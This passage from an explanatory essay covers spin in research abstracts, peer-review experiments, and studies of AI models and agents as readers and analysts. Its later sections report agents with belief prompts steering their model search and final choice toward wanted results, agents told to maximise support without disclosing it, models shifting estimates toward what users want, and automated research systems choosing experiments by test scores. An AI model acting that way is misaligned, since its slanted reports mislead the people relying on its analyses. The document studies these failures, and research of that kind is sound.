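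Language models make much larger counts possible. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* (Perlis, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to screen 663 abstracts from three leading psychiatry journals, prompting it with a definition of spin and a list of its types. The model flagged 44.6 per cent as possibly or probably containing spin, and the odds of being flagged fell by about 8 per cent with each later year of publication. On 60 test abstracts whose status was known, it caught every one with spin but wrongly flagged 9 per cent of those without. If its error rates were the same on the journal abstracts, the true share with spin would be about 39 per cent.

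### Is spin in the eye of the coder?

Judging whether a sentence is too enthusiastic is subjective, and the coders who label it as spin may simply be stricter than its authors. Researchers in the field acknowledge this problem. *Interpretation of Results of Studies Evaluating an Intervention*, a study of health news, lists the subjectivity of assessing spin as its first limitation.

The usual safeguard is to have two people code each paper independently and then measure their agreement. The raw percentage can overstate their reliability, because two coders who each randomly mark 90 per cent of abstracts as spun will still agree on 82 per cent. The statistic *kappa* corrects for this, with 0 meaning agreement no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Khan and colleagues reported kappas between 0.64 and 0.79 for the different sections of a paper, which statisticians conventionally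 call substantial agreement.

Tier and colleagues found weaker agreement between raters. Their raters agreed on between 72.5 and 95.6 per cent of abstracts, depending on the item, but several kappas were low. Agreement was weak even on the seemingly factual question of whether the abstract had left out a primary outcome. More than a quarter of the trials had no stated primary outcome, so the raters had to treat every outcome in those trials as primary, which may have made the item harder to score.

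Even high agreement between coders would not show that their coding is correct, because two coders trained on the same guidelines can share the same mistaken standard. Chiu and colleagues' review included 34 reports that assessed published papers, and only two of them hid details such as the authors, funder or journal from the coders. Different teams can also find very different rates of spin in the same field. *Evaluation of "Spin" in the Abstracts of Randomized Controlled Trial Reports* found spin in 18 of 66 cardiology abstracts, or 27 per cent, less than half of Khan and colleagues' figure. The samples also differed, so differences between coders may not explain the whole gap.

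The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. The broader finding that spin is common is more reliable, because most of these teams found it in at least a quarter of the abstracts they examined, and some of the techniques are easy to identify. For example, a coder can easily see when a conclusion claims a benefit without mentioning that the primary outcome was not significant. Whether this misleads readers is a separate question, which researchers can test without relying on coders' guesses.

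### Does it change readers' minds?

Boutron and colleagues ran the first such test, the SPIIN trial, published in 2014. They took 30 abstracts that contained spin, all from cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes, and wrote a neutral version of each. Yun and colleagues explain that each rewrite stayed within 25 words of the original's length, and that both versions replaced the drugs' names with labels such as "treatment A". Boutron's team then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one abstract each, half with spin and half without. The clinicians were experts who had written up trials, run them or reviewed grant applications.

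The main question was whether treatment A would benefit patients, on a scale from 0 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely). According to The ASCO Post's *Abstract 'Spin' Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*, the average answer was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference of 0.71 points had a 95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be tiny or quite noticeable. Readers of the spun abstracts were also more interested in reading the full paper (5.1 against 4.3), but they rated the trial's methods as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1). Perhaps they sensed that something was wrong, but they still thought better of the treatment.

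Later trials asked similar questions of other readers. The table gives the average rating with spin minus the average without it.

| Readers | What they read | Difference on a 0–10 scale (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and carers | News of animal or laboratory studies | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Patients and carers | News of early trials without randomisation | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Patients and carers | News of randomised trials | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
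| Cancer clinicians (SPIIN) | Abstracts | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| Clinicians and researchers | Abstracts on treatments for depression | 0.53 (−0.01 to 1.07) |
| Family doctors in Japan | Abstracts | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.42) |

The news results come from Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019), in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news*. They recruited 900 members of an online patient community, more than half of whom said they relied on health news when making health decisions. The effects are large, but they combine two changes, because the researchers both deleted spin and added cautions to the neutral stories. One caution said that fewer than 1 per cent of drugs tested on animals or cell cultures are approved for use in patients, which would lower readers' hopes even if the original story had contained no spin. The researchers had also picked stories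 with a lot of spin, so an ordinary news item would probably have less effect.

Journalists often repeat the scientists' own spin. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from abstract to news story. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to press releases and news items with the same spin. Of the 24 without spin, only three led to a press release that added it.

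Two trials found no clear effect on readers, but their results differ. *The impact of spin on the interpretations of abstracts* (2026) tested 190 clinicians and researchers and concluded that spin "did not convincingly impact" their view of the treatment. Its estimate of 0.53 is close to the SPIIN result, and its interval only just includes zero. The abstract adds that the data did not convincingly support the absence of an effect either. Citing this trial as evidence that spin is harmless would repeat the equivalence mistake of treating an inconclusive result as evidence of no effect. A preprint of the paper reports that the researchers sent 6,794 invitations, and a better response might have given a clear answer.

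The Japanese result is more informative, because its narrow interval rules out an effect as large as SPIIN's estimate. Tsujimoto, Aoki and colleagues, who ran that trial, explain in *Physician characteristics associated with proper assessment of overstated conclusions in research abstracts* (2019) that they added the missing information where an original abstract had failed to report its primary outcome properly. The doctors could therefore check the overstated conclusion against the main result, and they rated overstated conclusions as about one point less valid than sound ones. This suggests that readers can discount enthusiastic wording when they can see the relevant number, but it does not prove it, because the two trials also differed in their readers and abstracts, and SPIIN's breast cancer abstract did include its primary result.

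The doctors who had led clinical research were more likely to mark down an overstated conclusion, but they were also harder on sound ones. Among doctors who read an abstract without overstatement, 47 of the 94 with this experience (50%) rated its conclusion as valid, compared with 112 of the 187 without it (60%). Their apparent skill at spotting spin may partly be a general habit of distrust.

Jankowski and colleagues found a much bigger shift using an imaginary drug trial. They randomly gave 297 readers, mostly French students in health subjects, one of four abstracts and asked whether they agreed that Naranex was better than Bulofil, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the result was non-significant, the median answer was 1 (complete disagreement) without spin and 6 with it. Changing the *p*-value from 0.06 to 0.04 without adding spin, and keeping the estimated benefit at 1.31 points, raised the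 median from 1 to 7. The two results are almost equally strong evidence for Naranex, so most of these readers were reacting to the label "significant". Adding spin to the significant result made no visible difference because the median was already at the top of the scale.

Readers of the plain abstract also misread the result. A difference of 1.31 points with an interval that barely crosses zero gives little reason to *deny* that Naranex is better. The words "no statistically significant difference" seem to have misled them in the opposite direction from the spin, so the gap between readers of the two versions overstates how far the spin moved people from a fair reading.

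### Language models as readers

Many people now learn about research from a language model's summary, and an AI agent may read hundreds of abstracts before planning an experiment. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the SPIIN abstracts and asked them the same questions as the clinicians. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, nearly five times the clinicians' difference of 0.71. Spin raised every model's ratings by more than it had raised the clinicians'.

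Most of the models could recognise spin to some extent. When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, they were right 67 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97 per cent of the time. Yet even the models that were good at this task rated treatments more highly after reading spun abstracts, because they did not apply this ability unless the question called for it.

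The spin also remained when the models rewrote the abstracts for a ten-year-old's reading level. Three models then rated the treatments from these summaries alone, and their ratings were between 2.5 and 4.3 points higher when the original abstract had contained spin. The figures show that simplifying the language left much of the favourable impression in place, but not how far a patient would be misled, because no people rated the summaries and the three models were themselves susceptible to spin.

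Telling the model whether the abstract contained spin reduced the average difference between ratings of spun and neutral abstracts from 3.38 points to 1.94. Asking the model to decide for itself whether there was spin before rating the treatment reduced it to 1.14, though this two-step instruction worked less well on a second set of 150 abstracts from other areas of medicine. In one example, GPT-4o Mini had rated a screening technique 7 after reading the spun abstract and 3 after the neutral one. With the two-step instruction, it gave 4 and 2, so both scores fell. A smaller difference does not by itself mean better judgement, because a model that gave every treatment a 2 would show no effect of spin and still be useless as a reader.

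A model's summary can overstate a finding even when the original text does not. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes that make a claim broader: dropping the limits on who was studied, moving from past to present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one abstract reported that a drug at two specified doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease.

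When DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o or LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised medical abstracts, the share of texts with such broad conclusions rose by 26 to 73 percentage points. The change was much smaller for the Claude models, between −1 and 20 points. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared three of the models with experts who summarise papers for other doctors, and the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries. This measure includes some harmless changes. If a trial found that coffee "did not" increase irregular heartbeats, a summary saying that it "does not" counts as broader, though few readers would be misled. The summaries of the diabetes trial and others like it are more worrying because a doctor might act on them.

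Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion overall. DeepSeek's excess over the original abstracts rose from 26 points to 67, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracy may have prompted it, much as telling people not to think of something brings it to mind, but they did not test this. Yun and colleagues' instruction gave the model a specific fault to look for, which may be why it worked better, though the two teams used different tasks and mostly different models. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effects may have changed a good deal since. Because DeepSeek and Claude responded in opposite ways, it makes sense to test a warning on the model that will do the reading.

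## Do peer reviewers notice?

A journal typically sends a submission to two or three researchers in the same field, who advise the editor on whether to publish it. These reviewers read the whole paper and look for faults, whereas the clinicians in the SPIIN trial read one abstract and gave a quick opinion of a treatment. Most readers are unlikely to notice slant that the reviewers miss.

### Papers with planted flaws

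Researchers can measure what reviewers catch by sending them a paper with known faults. Baxt and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, wrote up a fictitious trial of the drug propranolol for migraine, with 10 major and 13 minor errors. They sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal, and 203 returned a review. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) added eight weaknesses to a real paper that the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, had accepted, and received 221 reports on it. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 *BMJ* reviewers with three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors.

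| Experiment | Main flaws planted | Average number found |
|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 3.4 |
| Godlee, Gale and Martyn | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.6 |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.7 |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 |

No reviewer in Godlee's experiment found more than five of the eight weaknesses. Richard Smith, who edited the *BMJ* at the time, recalled in Times Higher Education's *The peer review drugs don't work* that a fifth of the reviewers found none.

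Most of the planted flaws were errors of method. In all three of Schroter's papers, reviewers most often caught a biased procedure for assigning participants to groups. More than 60 per cent of those who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40 per cent of other reviewers. A reviewer can find a flaw like this by checking the methods section against a mental list of what a good trial needs.

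Baxt's paper also drew a conclusion that its results did not support, which is much closer to slant. Sixty-eight per cent of the reviewers did not notice, although the paper gave them both the results and the conclusion. If two of the reviewers were picked at random, there would be a 54 per cent chance that at least one had noticed (1 − 0.68²), and with three the chance would be 69 per cent. That is some protection, but Baxt's team wrote a bad paper on purpose, and reviewers would presumably miss a more careful overstatement more often.

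These counts may understate what reviewers saw. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care who reviewed one of the *BMJ*'s test papers, later wrote that she had called it unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to provide more, but the editors never asked. Her review gave them what they needed, yet the experiment would have credited her with three errors at most. She also complained that the journal treated reviewing as spotting errors when it should involve interpretation and judgement. Smith replied in *Times Higher Education* that some of the planted errors did concern interpretation.

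Greenhalgh's explanation fits the reviewers who rejected the paper. Those who wanted to publish it had no reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors. In Baxt's experiment, the 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39 per cent of the major errors, while the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17 per cent. Schroter's team found the same pattern. Some reviewers stop once they have found enough errors to reject a paper, but others clearly miss serious ones.

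### Can better reviewing fix it?

Godlee's team hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports. In every group, reviewers found an average of 1.7 to 2.1 weaknesses. Reviewers who did not know who the authors were had about half the odds of recommending rejection, though they found just as many weaknesses.

Training did slightly better. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the *BMJ* trial, describes giving one group of reviewers a full-day workshop and another a package to study at home. On the next paper, the workshop group found 2.96 of the nine major errors and the home-study group 3.14, compared with 2.13 for reviewers without training. About six months later, the trained groups were still ahead by 0.47 and 0.66 errors, but the differences were no longer significant after adjustment.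 The abstract fairly describes the evidence of benefit as gone by then, but the benefit itself may have remained. Even at best, trained reviewers missed about two-thirds of the major errors.

Later reviews of the evidence are no more encouraging. Cochrane, an organisation that compiles evidence on health care, examined ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. Adding a statistical reviewer looks more promising. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (2016) pooled two trials in which journals did this, and the final papers were better. In an earlier survey of clinical journals, reported in the Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts*, nearly all the editors rated methodological criteria highly, but only 42 per cent of their review forms covered statistics.

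### What reviewers do about spin

Lazarus and colleagues (2016) studied how reviewers treat spin that authors write themselves, rather than artificially planted errors. They examined 128 papers on treatments, none of them randomised trials, in journals that publish reviewers' reports. They compared the submitted manuscripts with the published versions and looked for spin that reviewers had mentioned.

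Reviewers pointed out at least one example of spin in 70 of the 128 manuscripts (55%). They identified 123 examples in all, and the authors completely removed 82, so authors often comply when reviewers object. But for 19 papers (15%), reviewers asked the authors to *add* spin, and in 11 cases the authors did. Reviewers also failed to identify spin in the abstract's conclusion in 97 papers. Lazarus and colleagues decided what counted as spin, and they may have been stricter than most reviewers. Even so, the reviewers had the least effect on the abstract's conclusion, which is the part busy clinicians are most likely to read.

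Hopewell and colleagues (2014) found a similar mixture in 93 reports of randomised trials. After review, 27 had conclusions that better reflected the results. Reviewers also prompted some authors to add unplanned analyses, which create more chances of finding a significant result.

Reviewers do more about spin when their job includes looking for it. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), an American research funder, has to publish a final report on every project it pays for. Its editors cannot reject a report, so they send it back until it meets the funder's standards. Mayo-Wilson, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Peer review reduces spin in PCORI research reports*, examined the comments on 64 of these reports. Reviewers or editors had pointed out spin in 55 of them (86%). The report authors changed the text in 38 of those 55 and gave a satisfactory reason for not changing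 it in another nine.

The figure could be higher because the reviewers usually include a methodologist and authors must report every outcome in the approved research plan. However, the study had no comparison group, and it counted a comment as addressed if the authors made some reasonable change, even if the same problem remained elsewhere. The title therefore slightly overstates what the study measured.

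The benefit was also limited to the funder's own reports. Mayo-Wilson and colleagues found 44 journal articles from these projects to which the comments on spin could apply, and 27 of them contained the same spin. It appeared in 63 per cent of the articles accepted before the authors received the funder's comments and 58 per cent of those accepted afterwards. Some authors had evidently removed a claim from their report to the funder but kept it in the journal article.

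### Welcome results get an easier reading

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, asked 75 reviewers for a psychology journal to judge manuscripts that described identical experimental procedures. Some manuscripts reported results that supported the field's dominant view, and others reported results against it. Reviewers were more likely to reject a manuscript with results against the dominant view. Reviewers also disagreed widely, even about nearly identical manuscripts.

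Emerson and colleagues (2010) ran a larger version of this test with two medical journals, using two versions of an invented randomised trial. The treatment affected the main outcome in only one version. The team deliberately gave both versions the same five errors, which Science News' *Journal bias* describes as subtle enough to require careful reading. About 97 per cent of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, and 80 per cent recommended publishing the other.

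The reviewers also applied different standards to the same work. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, they found an average of 0.85 errors in the version that reported no difference and 0.41 in the positive one. They scored the methods section 7.53 in the no-difference version and 8.24 in the positive one, although it was word for word the same. Identical methods don't merit a higher score because the result is positive, though a reviewer could reasonably find such a result more interesting or wonder whether a trial without one was too small.

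The size of this bias is uncertain. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a later study that found a real but not huge preference. Authors may also do much of the filtering before they submit. The Peer Review Congress abstracts include a study of 200 papers submitted to two Spanish medical journals, half published and half rejected. Of the 146 that tested a hypothesis, 143 had positive results. The study concluded that any bias came from authors, not editors, but three negative papers are far too few to show how editors treat such papers.

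An analyst who slants a report usually slants it towards a result that somebody wants. If the reviewers want that result too, they are likely to check the report less carefully than they would check an honest report of a disappointing result. Reviewers who dislike the result may be better at finding faults in the report, so an editor has good reason to choose at least one sceptic.

### How much depends on who reviews?

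Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, where large committees of reviewers decide on thousands of papers at once. One of the largest, NeurIPS, has twice tested the consistency of its reviewing by sending a sample of submissions to two committees that did not know each other's decisions.

Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment as the conference's programme chairs and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 2021 repeat, in which the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of 882 papers.

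These percentages look reassuring until one allows for how few papers the conference accepts. Suppose each committee accepts 23 per cent of papers by lottery. They will disagree whenever one accepts and the other does not, which happens with probability

2 × 0.23 × 0.77 ≈ 0.35.

The real committees did better than 35 per cent, but not by much. In both years, about half the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other. The committees agreed much more about rejections. More than four-fifths of the papers that one rejected were also rejected by the other.

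The two committees could disagree without either being wrong, because competent reviewers may value novelty and thoroughness differently. Neither experiment measured whether the papers were slanted. The results do mean that a fault one set of reviewers would treat as fatal may not trouble another, so resubmitting a rejected paper can get it accepted. If a borderline paper has a one-in-four chance at each conference, and the decisions are independent, its chance of getting into at least one of four is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68 per cent. Later reviewers will not normally know what the earlier ones objected to.

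### The analyses a reviewer cannot see

In all these experiments on flaws and spin, a careful reviewer could in principle have found the fault by reading the manuscript. But slant in the search or the selection may leave no sign there. Gunsilius and colleagues imagine a minimum-wage study in which an agent reports on teenagers. A reviewer would rightly accept that choice, since many teenagers earn low wages, and couldn't tell from the paper that the agent would have reported on adults if their response had been larger.

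Better reviewing cannot fully solve this problem, because a reviewer can correctly judge from the analysis itself that it is reasonable and still not know whether the analyst picked it for its result. The same applies when human experts or AI systems review an agent's write-up without its logs.

Reviewers can ask for *robustness checks*, which repeat an analysis with some of the choices changed to see whether the result holds. This works well when the reviewer can name the missing analysis. In the hypothetical comparison of training methods, a reviewer could ask how method B scored on translation. The author would then have to report the six-point loss, refuse, or lie, all of which would be worse for them than the original omission.

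A looser request leaves the author much freer to choose what to report. Suppose the author has already run 200 specifications, and 30 gave a significant result in the wanted direction. The paper reports one of the 30. When a reviewer asks whether the finding is robust, the author adds five more of them. If someone drew six specifications at random from the 200, the chance of all six being favourable would be about one in 140,000. A reader who takes the six for a fair sample will therefore find them very convincing, although they show only that at least six of the 200 were favourable.

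A reviewer's request can sound specific and still leave the author a choice. "Control for differences between countries" might mean adding national income, adding unemployment, comparing each country only with itself over time, or some combination of these. If there are eight acceptable methods, and each independently has a 15 per cent chance of giving the result the author wants, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85⁸, or 73 per cent. The author can report that one and truthfully say that the finding passed the check.

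Robustness checks can mislead honest authors too, because analyses of the same data share much of the same chance error. Suppose there is no real effect, but the main estimate happens to lie 2.5 standard errors above zero. If the estimate from a second analysis has a correlation of 0.9 with the first, and the noise in both is normally distributed, it is expected to lie 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 standard errors above zero, which is still beyond the usual threshold of 1.96. The check will probably "confirm" the result, whereas the expected estimate from a new, independent dataset would be zero. Such a check can show that a result does not depend on one odd choice, but it gives little protection against a sample that shows an effect by chance.

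If a check fails, the author can argue that the specification was inappropriate. Sometimes this will be true, and the reviewer may struggle to tell when, as the dispute over Borjas and Breznau's specifications suggests.

A reviewer learns more by specifying the details of an analysis in the request, because the author then has fewer results to choose from. For example, the reviewer could ask for the teenage and adult estimates side by side, with the same controls and the same years. But the reviewer has to guess where the weakness lies, and an author who has already run hundreds of analyses knows which requests would expose it. An analyst who needed a week for each specification could seldom prepare this thoroughly. An AI agent could run 200 analyses before the paper is submitted for about $336, at the $1.68 per analysis that Miao and colleagues paid. A reviewer with access to the data could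 run alternatives just as cheaply, but still wouldn't know which ones the author had seen and left out.

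## Do AI agents steer an analysis toward a wanted answer?

The dispute over the immigration teams is hard to settle partly because nobody can assign political beliefs to researchers at random. Teams with different politics also differed in discipline and experience. With AI agents, an experimenter can instruct copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs and keep everything else the same, so a consistent difference in their results must come from the instructions. The experimenter can also log the analyses the agents ran but did not report.

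### Opposite beliefs, same data

Miao and colleagues did this with four questions on which published research disagrees:

- Does immigration change how much people support the welfare state?
- Is coffee good or bad for health?
- Does using social media harm teenagers' mental health?
- Does the balance between two groups of gut bacteria influence body mass index?

Each agent received a dataset and a *persona prompt*, an instruction that assigns it a belief or role before it starts work. On immigration and coffee, one persona was favourable and the other hostile. On the other two questions, one believed in the effect and the other was sceptical. Every agent was told to analyse the data rigorously, and none was told to reach a particular result.

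The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each one fitted ten statistical models per round for ten rounds, reviewing its earlier results before choosing the next ten. It then had to pick one of its 100 models as its main finding. Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents per persona on each question, 160 in all, and kept the 137 whose final analysis passed a check for serious errors.

On the immigration question, the pro-immigration agents tended to report positive effects on support for welfare, and the anti-immigration agents negative ones. For a one-percentage-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, the two groups' average estimates of the change in support differed by two percentage points (0.020). Opposite personas also produced different results on the other three questions.

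Miao and colleagues conclude that the agents reproduced 72 per cent of the ideological gap between human teams. That percentage deserves little weight, partly because the human gap is disputed. According to their methods section, they also sorted the human teams by whether they believed that immigration reduces support for welfare, and someone can believe that and still want more immigration. The gap between the two groups of agents is better evidence because it does not depend on the human teams.

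The agents disagreed even more about statistical significance. A *Z-statistic* is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about −2 are conventionally considered significant. The two groups of agents differed by 5.7 in their Z-statistics, enough for one group to report a significant increase and the other a significant decrease. The difference for the human teams was 0.6.

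Miao and colleagues tested whether the agents would still disagree without a real effect in the data. They shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so that any remaining link with attitudes to welfare was due to chance. The gap shrank to 0.008 but did not disappear, so the agents could find support for opposite beliefs in essentially random data. The gap may be larger in the real data because genuine differences between countries push some kinds of analysis consistently one way.

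A similar gap appeared in another version, where every agent had to estimate the effect of the same measure of immigration on the same combined score for welfare support. Vague questions therefore do not explain the result either. The gap also appeared when Miao and colleagues replaced Claude with OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.4.

### How the gap grew

In the first round, agents with opposite personas got nearly identical results on all four questions. The gap widened as they decided what to try next, and again when they picked a model to report. Miao and colleagues attribute the growth from round one to round ten to search, and the jump from the round-ten average to the reported result to selection. If the gap were 0.002 in round one, 0.010 in round ten and 0.020 in the final reports, search would have added 0.008 and selection 0.010. In the study, search and selection both contributed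 substantially on every question.

The logs show some of the choices involved. Miao and colleagues pooled 4,392 acceptable specifications on immigration, including some from agents without a stated belief. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the yearly flow tended to give positive ones. The odds that a pro-immigration agent would use the flow were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent. Across all the recorded choices, pro-immigration agents tended to favour a choice more when its results were more positive on average (a rank correlation of 0.72).

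The two sides barely differed in round one, which suggests that the agents' personas did not make them prefer the yearly flow before they saw any results. It seems more likely that the agents learned which choices gave welcome answers and then found reasons to use them.

The experiment encouraged this behaviour. Miao and colleagues told agents to vary their models widely, submit ten of them and name exactly one as the main finding. They measured the final gap on that one model, so an agent could not give the whole spread as its answer. They also used persona prompts to tell agents to approach the analysis from a stated perspective, and reminded them of it at the start of every round. The results therefore show which way an agent leans when it has to choose, but not how often an ordinary agent would choose one result and leave out the rest.

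### Would a reviewer object?

Miao and colleagues asked reviewers whether each reported analysis had an error so serious that nobody should trust its estimate. A GPT-5.4 agent passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86 per cent), and the pass rate did not differ significantly between opposing personas. People with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then reviewed a sample of 40, and three of them judged each analysis. A majority passed 31 of the 40 (78 per cent).

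The human reviewers did not agree closely with one another. On a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance, they scored 0.30. On average, a reviewer passed 69 per cent of the analyses. If each reviewer had done this at random, the chance of at least two passes out of three would have been

0.69³ + 3 × 0.69² × 0.31 ≈ 0.77,

which is almost exactly the share that a majority did pass. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70 per cent. That is also what chance would produce if the AI passed 86 per cent of the sample and the human majority passed 78 per cent.

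These verdicts are therefore weak evidence of which analyses were sound. But they show that an agent with a strong belief can usually produce an analysis experts will accept, partly because experts disagree about what is unacceptable.

The test was also easier to pass than ordinary peer review. The reviewers read a structured summary of the data, controls and model rather than a full report with its claims, and they were instructed not to count a different reasonable choice as a mistake. Before the review, another AI agent checked each final script and repaired its statistical inference where necessary. The pass rates might have been lower without these repairs.

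### Holding a belief and following an order

Bertran and colleagues distinguished the effect of an agent's belief from that of an instruction to find support for a hypothesis. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3. The agents revisited the red-card question and tested whether AI assistance slows programmers down and whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The researchers fixed the quantity to be estimated for each question.

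Of the five personas, one was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis and one was convinced of it. The fourth was told to search for the strongest defensible support, and the fifth was told to maximise the support by almost any means short of fabrication, without disclosing this aim in its report. An AI auditor, also running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of every run and excluded runs with serious faults, such as invented results or the wrong estimand.

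| Persona | Runs excluded by the auditor |
|---|---|
| Doubts the hypothesis | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| Convinced of the hypothesis | 22% |
| Told to seek confirmation | 53% |
| Told to maximise support | 57% |

The share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported was higher with the most aggressive persona than with the doubting one, by 34 percentage points on the television news task and 66 points on the programming task. Leaving out the runs that the auditor excluded narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. Bertran and colleagues do not specify whether the 34-point and 66-point figures include those runs.

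Most of this movement came from the orders. The doubting and convinced personas differed only modestly in how often they supported the hypothesis, and their *p*-values were largely indistinguishable from those of neutral agents in two of the three datasets. An agent that searches for support because it was told to has a different fault from one that lets a belief bias its judgement, but both mislead the readers of their reports.

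The exclusion rates also varied by model. The auditor rejected more than 80 per cent of confirmation-seeking runs by Qwen3 Coder but fewer than half of those by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude's analyses may have been better, but the auditor was also Claude Sonnet 4.5 and may have been lenient towards analyses that resembled its own.

In a separate experiment, *Do Claude Code and Codex P-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 analyses based on four null results (findings of no clear effect) to test how agents respond to different kinds of request. The agents refused direct requests to p-hack, but some other requests led them to produce inflated estimates. Miao and colleagues, summarising this work and that of Bertran and colleagues, say that a hint about the preferred direction produced only modest shifts. Refusals therefore offer limited protection, because the agent has to recognise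 that a request amounts to p-hacking.

Differences in how the agents worked may explain why Miao and colleagues found a large effect of belief when these studies did not. Bertran and colleagues asked each agent for one complete analysis. Miao and colleagues made each agent fit 100 models, reminded it of its perspective ten times and then had it choose the best one. In their first round, before the agents had any results to react to, belief made almost no difference. Belief may have little effect on a single analysis but a much larger one over a long search, because it affects each decision about what to try next.

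That explanation is plausible but untested. The personas also differed, since one set was political while the other described an opinion about the hypothesis and asked for sound practice. An experiment could test the explanation by running the immigration agents for one, three and ten rounds, with and without the reminders. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) also separates a stated belief from a confirmatory instruction on the immigration question, though it focuses mainly on verdicts that change while the estimates do not.

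### When the right answer is known

Nobody knows the true effect in most of these datasets, so when two groups of agents get different results, at least one is wrong, but we can't tell which. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating prices at 50 hospitals over five years, during which 18 went through mergers. The mergers gradually raised prices by 7 to 10 per cent in three departments and had no effect in the other three. By the end, the average increase across all six departments was about 4.2 per cent. A competent analysis of the whole period would give an average increase of about 2 per cent, because the increases took time to build up.

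They gave the data to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some requests asked neutrally whether mergers raised prices. Others said the user wanted to show that mergers did, or did not, raise prices. Stating the wanted answer is closer to everyday use than a persona prompt, since people often tell an assistant what they hope to find. The experiment also used a second version of the data, relabelled as shops and revenue, and produced 2,160 responses across both versions.

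The best-performing models generally shifted their estimates towards the result the user wanted. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported much smaller effects when the user wanted to show that prices had not risen. Prices had in fact risen, so these shifts made the estimates less accurate. The models that were most accurate after a neutral request also tended to shift their estimates the most. Allen and Peterson suggest that more capable models can analyse the data in more ways and are better at inferring what the user wants.

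Their results could have other explanations. Their measure divides the drop in a model's estimate by its estimate after a neutral request, so a weak model that got the answer wrong under every request could look steady. They also counted a conclusion of "no effect" as an estimate of zero. If a model calculated an increase of 2 per cent and then dismissed it as insignificant, the measure would record a changed estimate even though only the model's conclusion had changed. And with just 14 models, the pattern could reflect how companies trained their latest models rather than capability.

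The basic finding holds despite these objections. Some of the most accurate models gave worse answers when a user expressed a wish, so a high score on neutral questions is not enough to show that a model will be reliable with a user who has a stake in the result.

### A preference built into the system

An agent can favour good-looking results even when its user has expressed no preference. Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They train models on the first, use the second (the *validation* data) to choose between them, and save the third (the *test* data) for a final score. If they instead choose the model with the best test score, that score will tend to be too high, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours those raised by chance.

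In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah examined how two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiment to take forward. They used each system's default models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the code for The AI Scientist v2. In each trial, the researchers gave the system five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on training and validation scores. At first the test scores followed the same order. The researchers then reversed only the test scores, so the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score.

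A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices both times. The table shows how often each system chose each candidate, over 200 trials per condition.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
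| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
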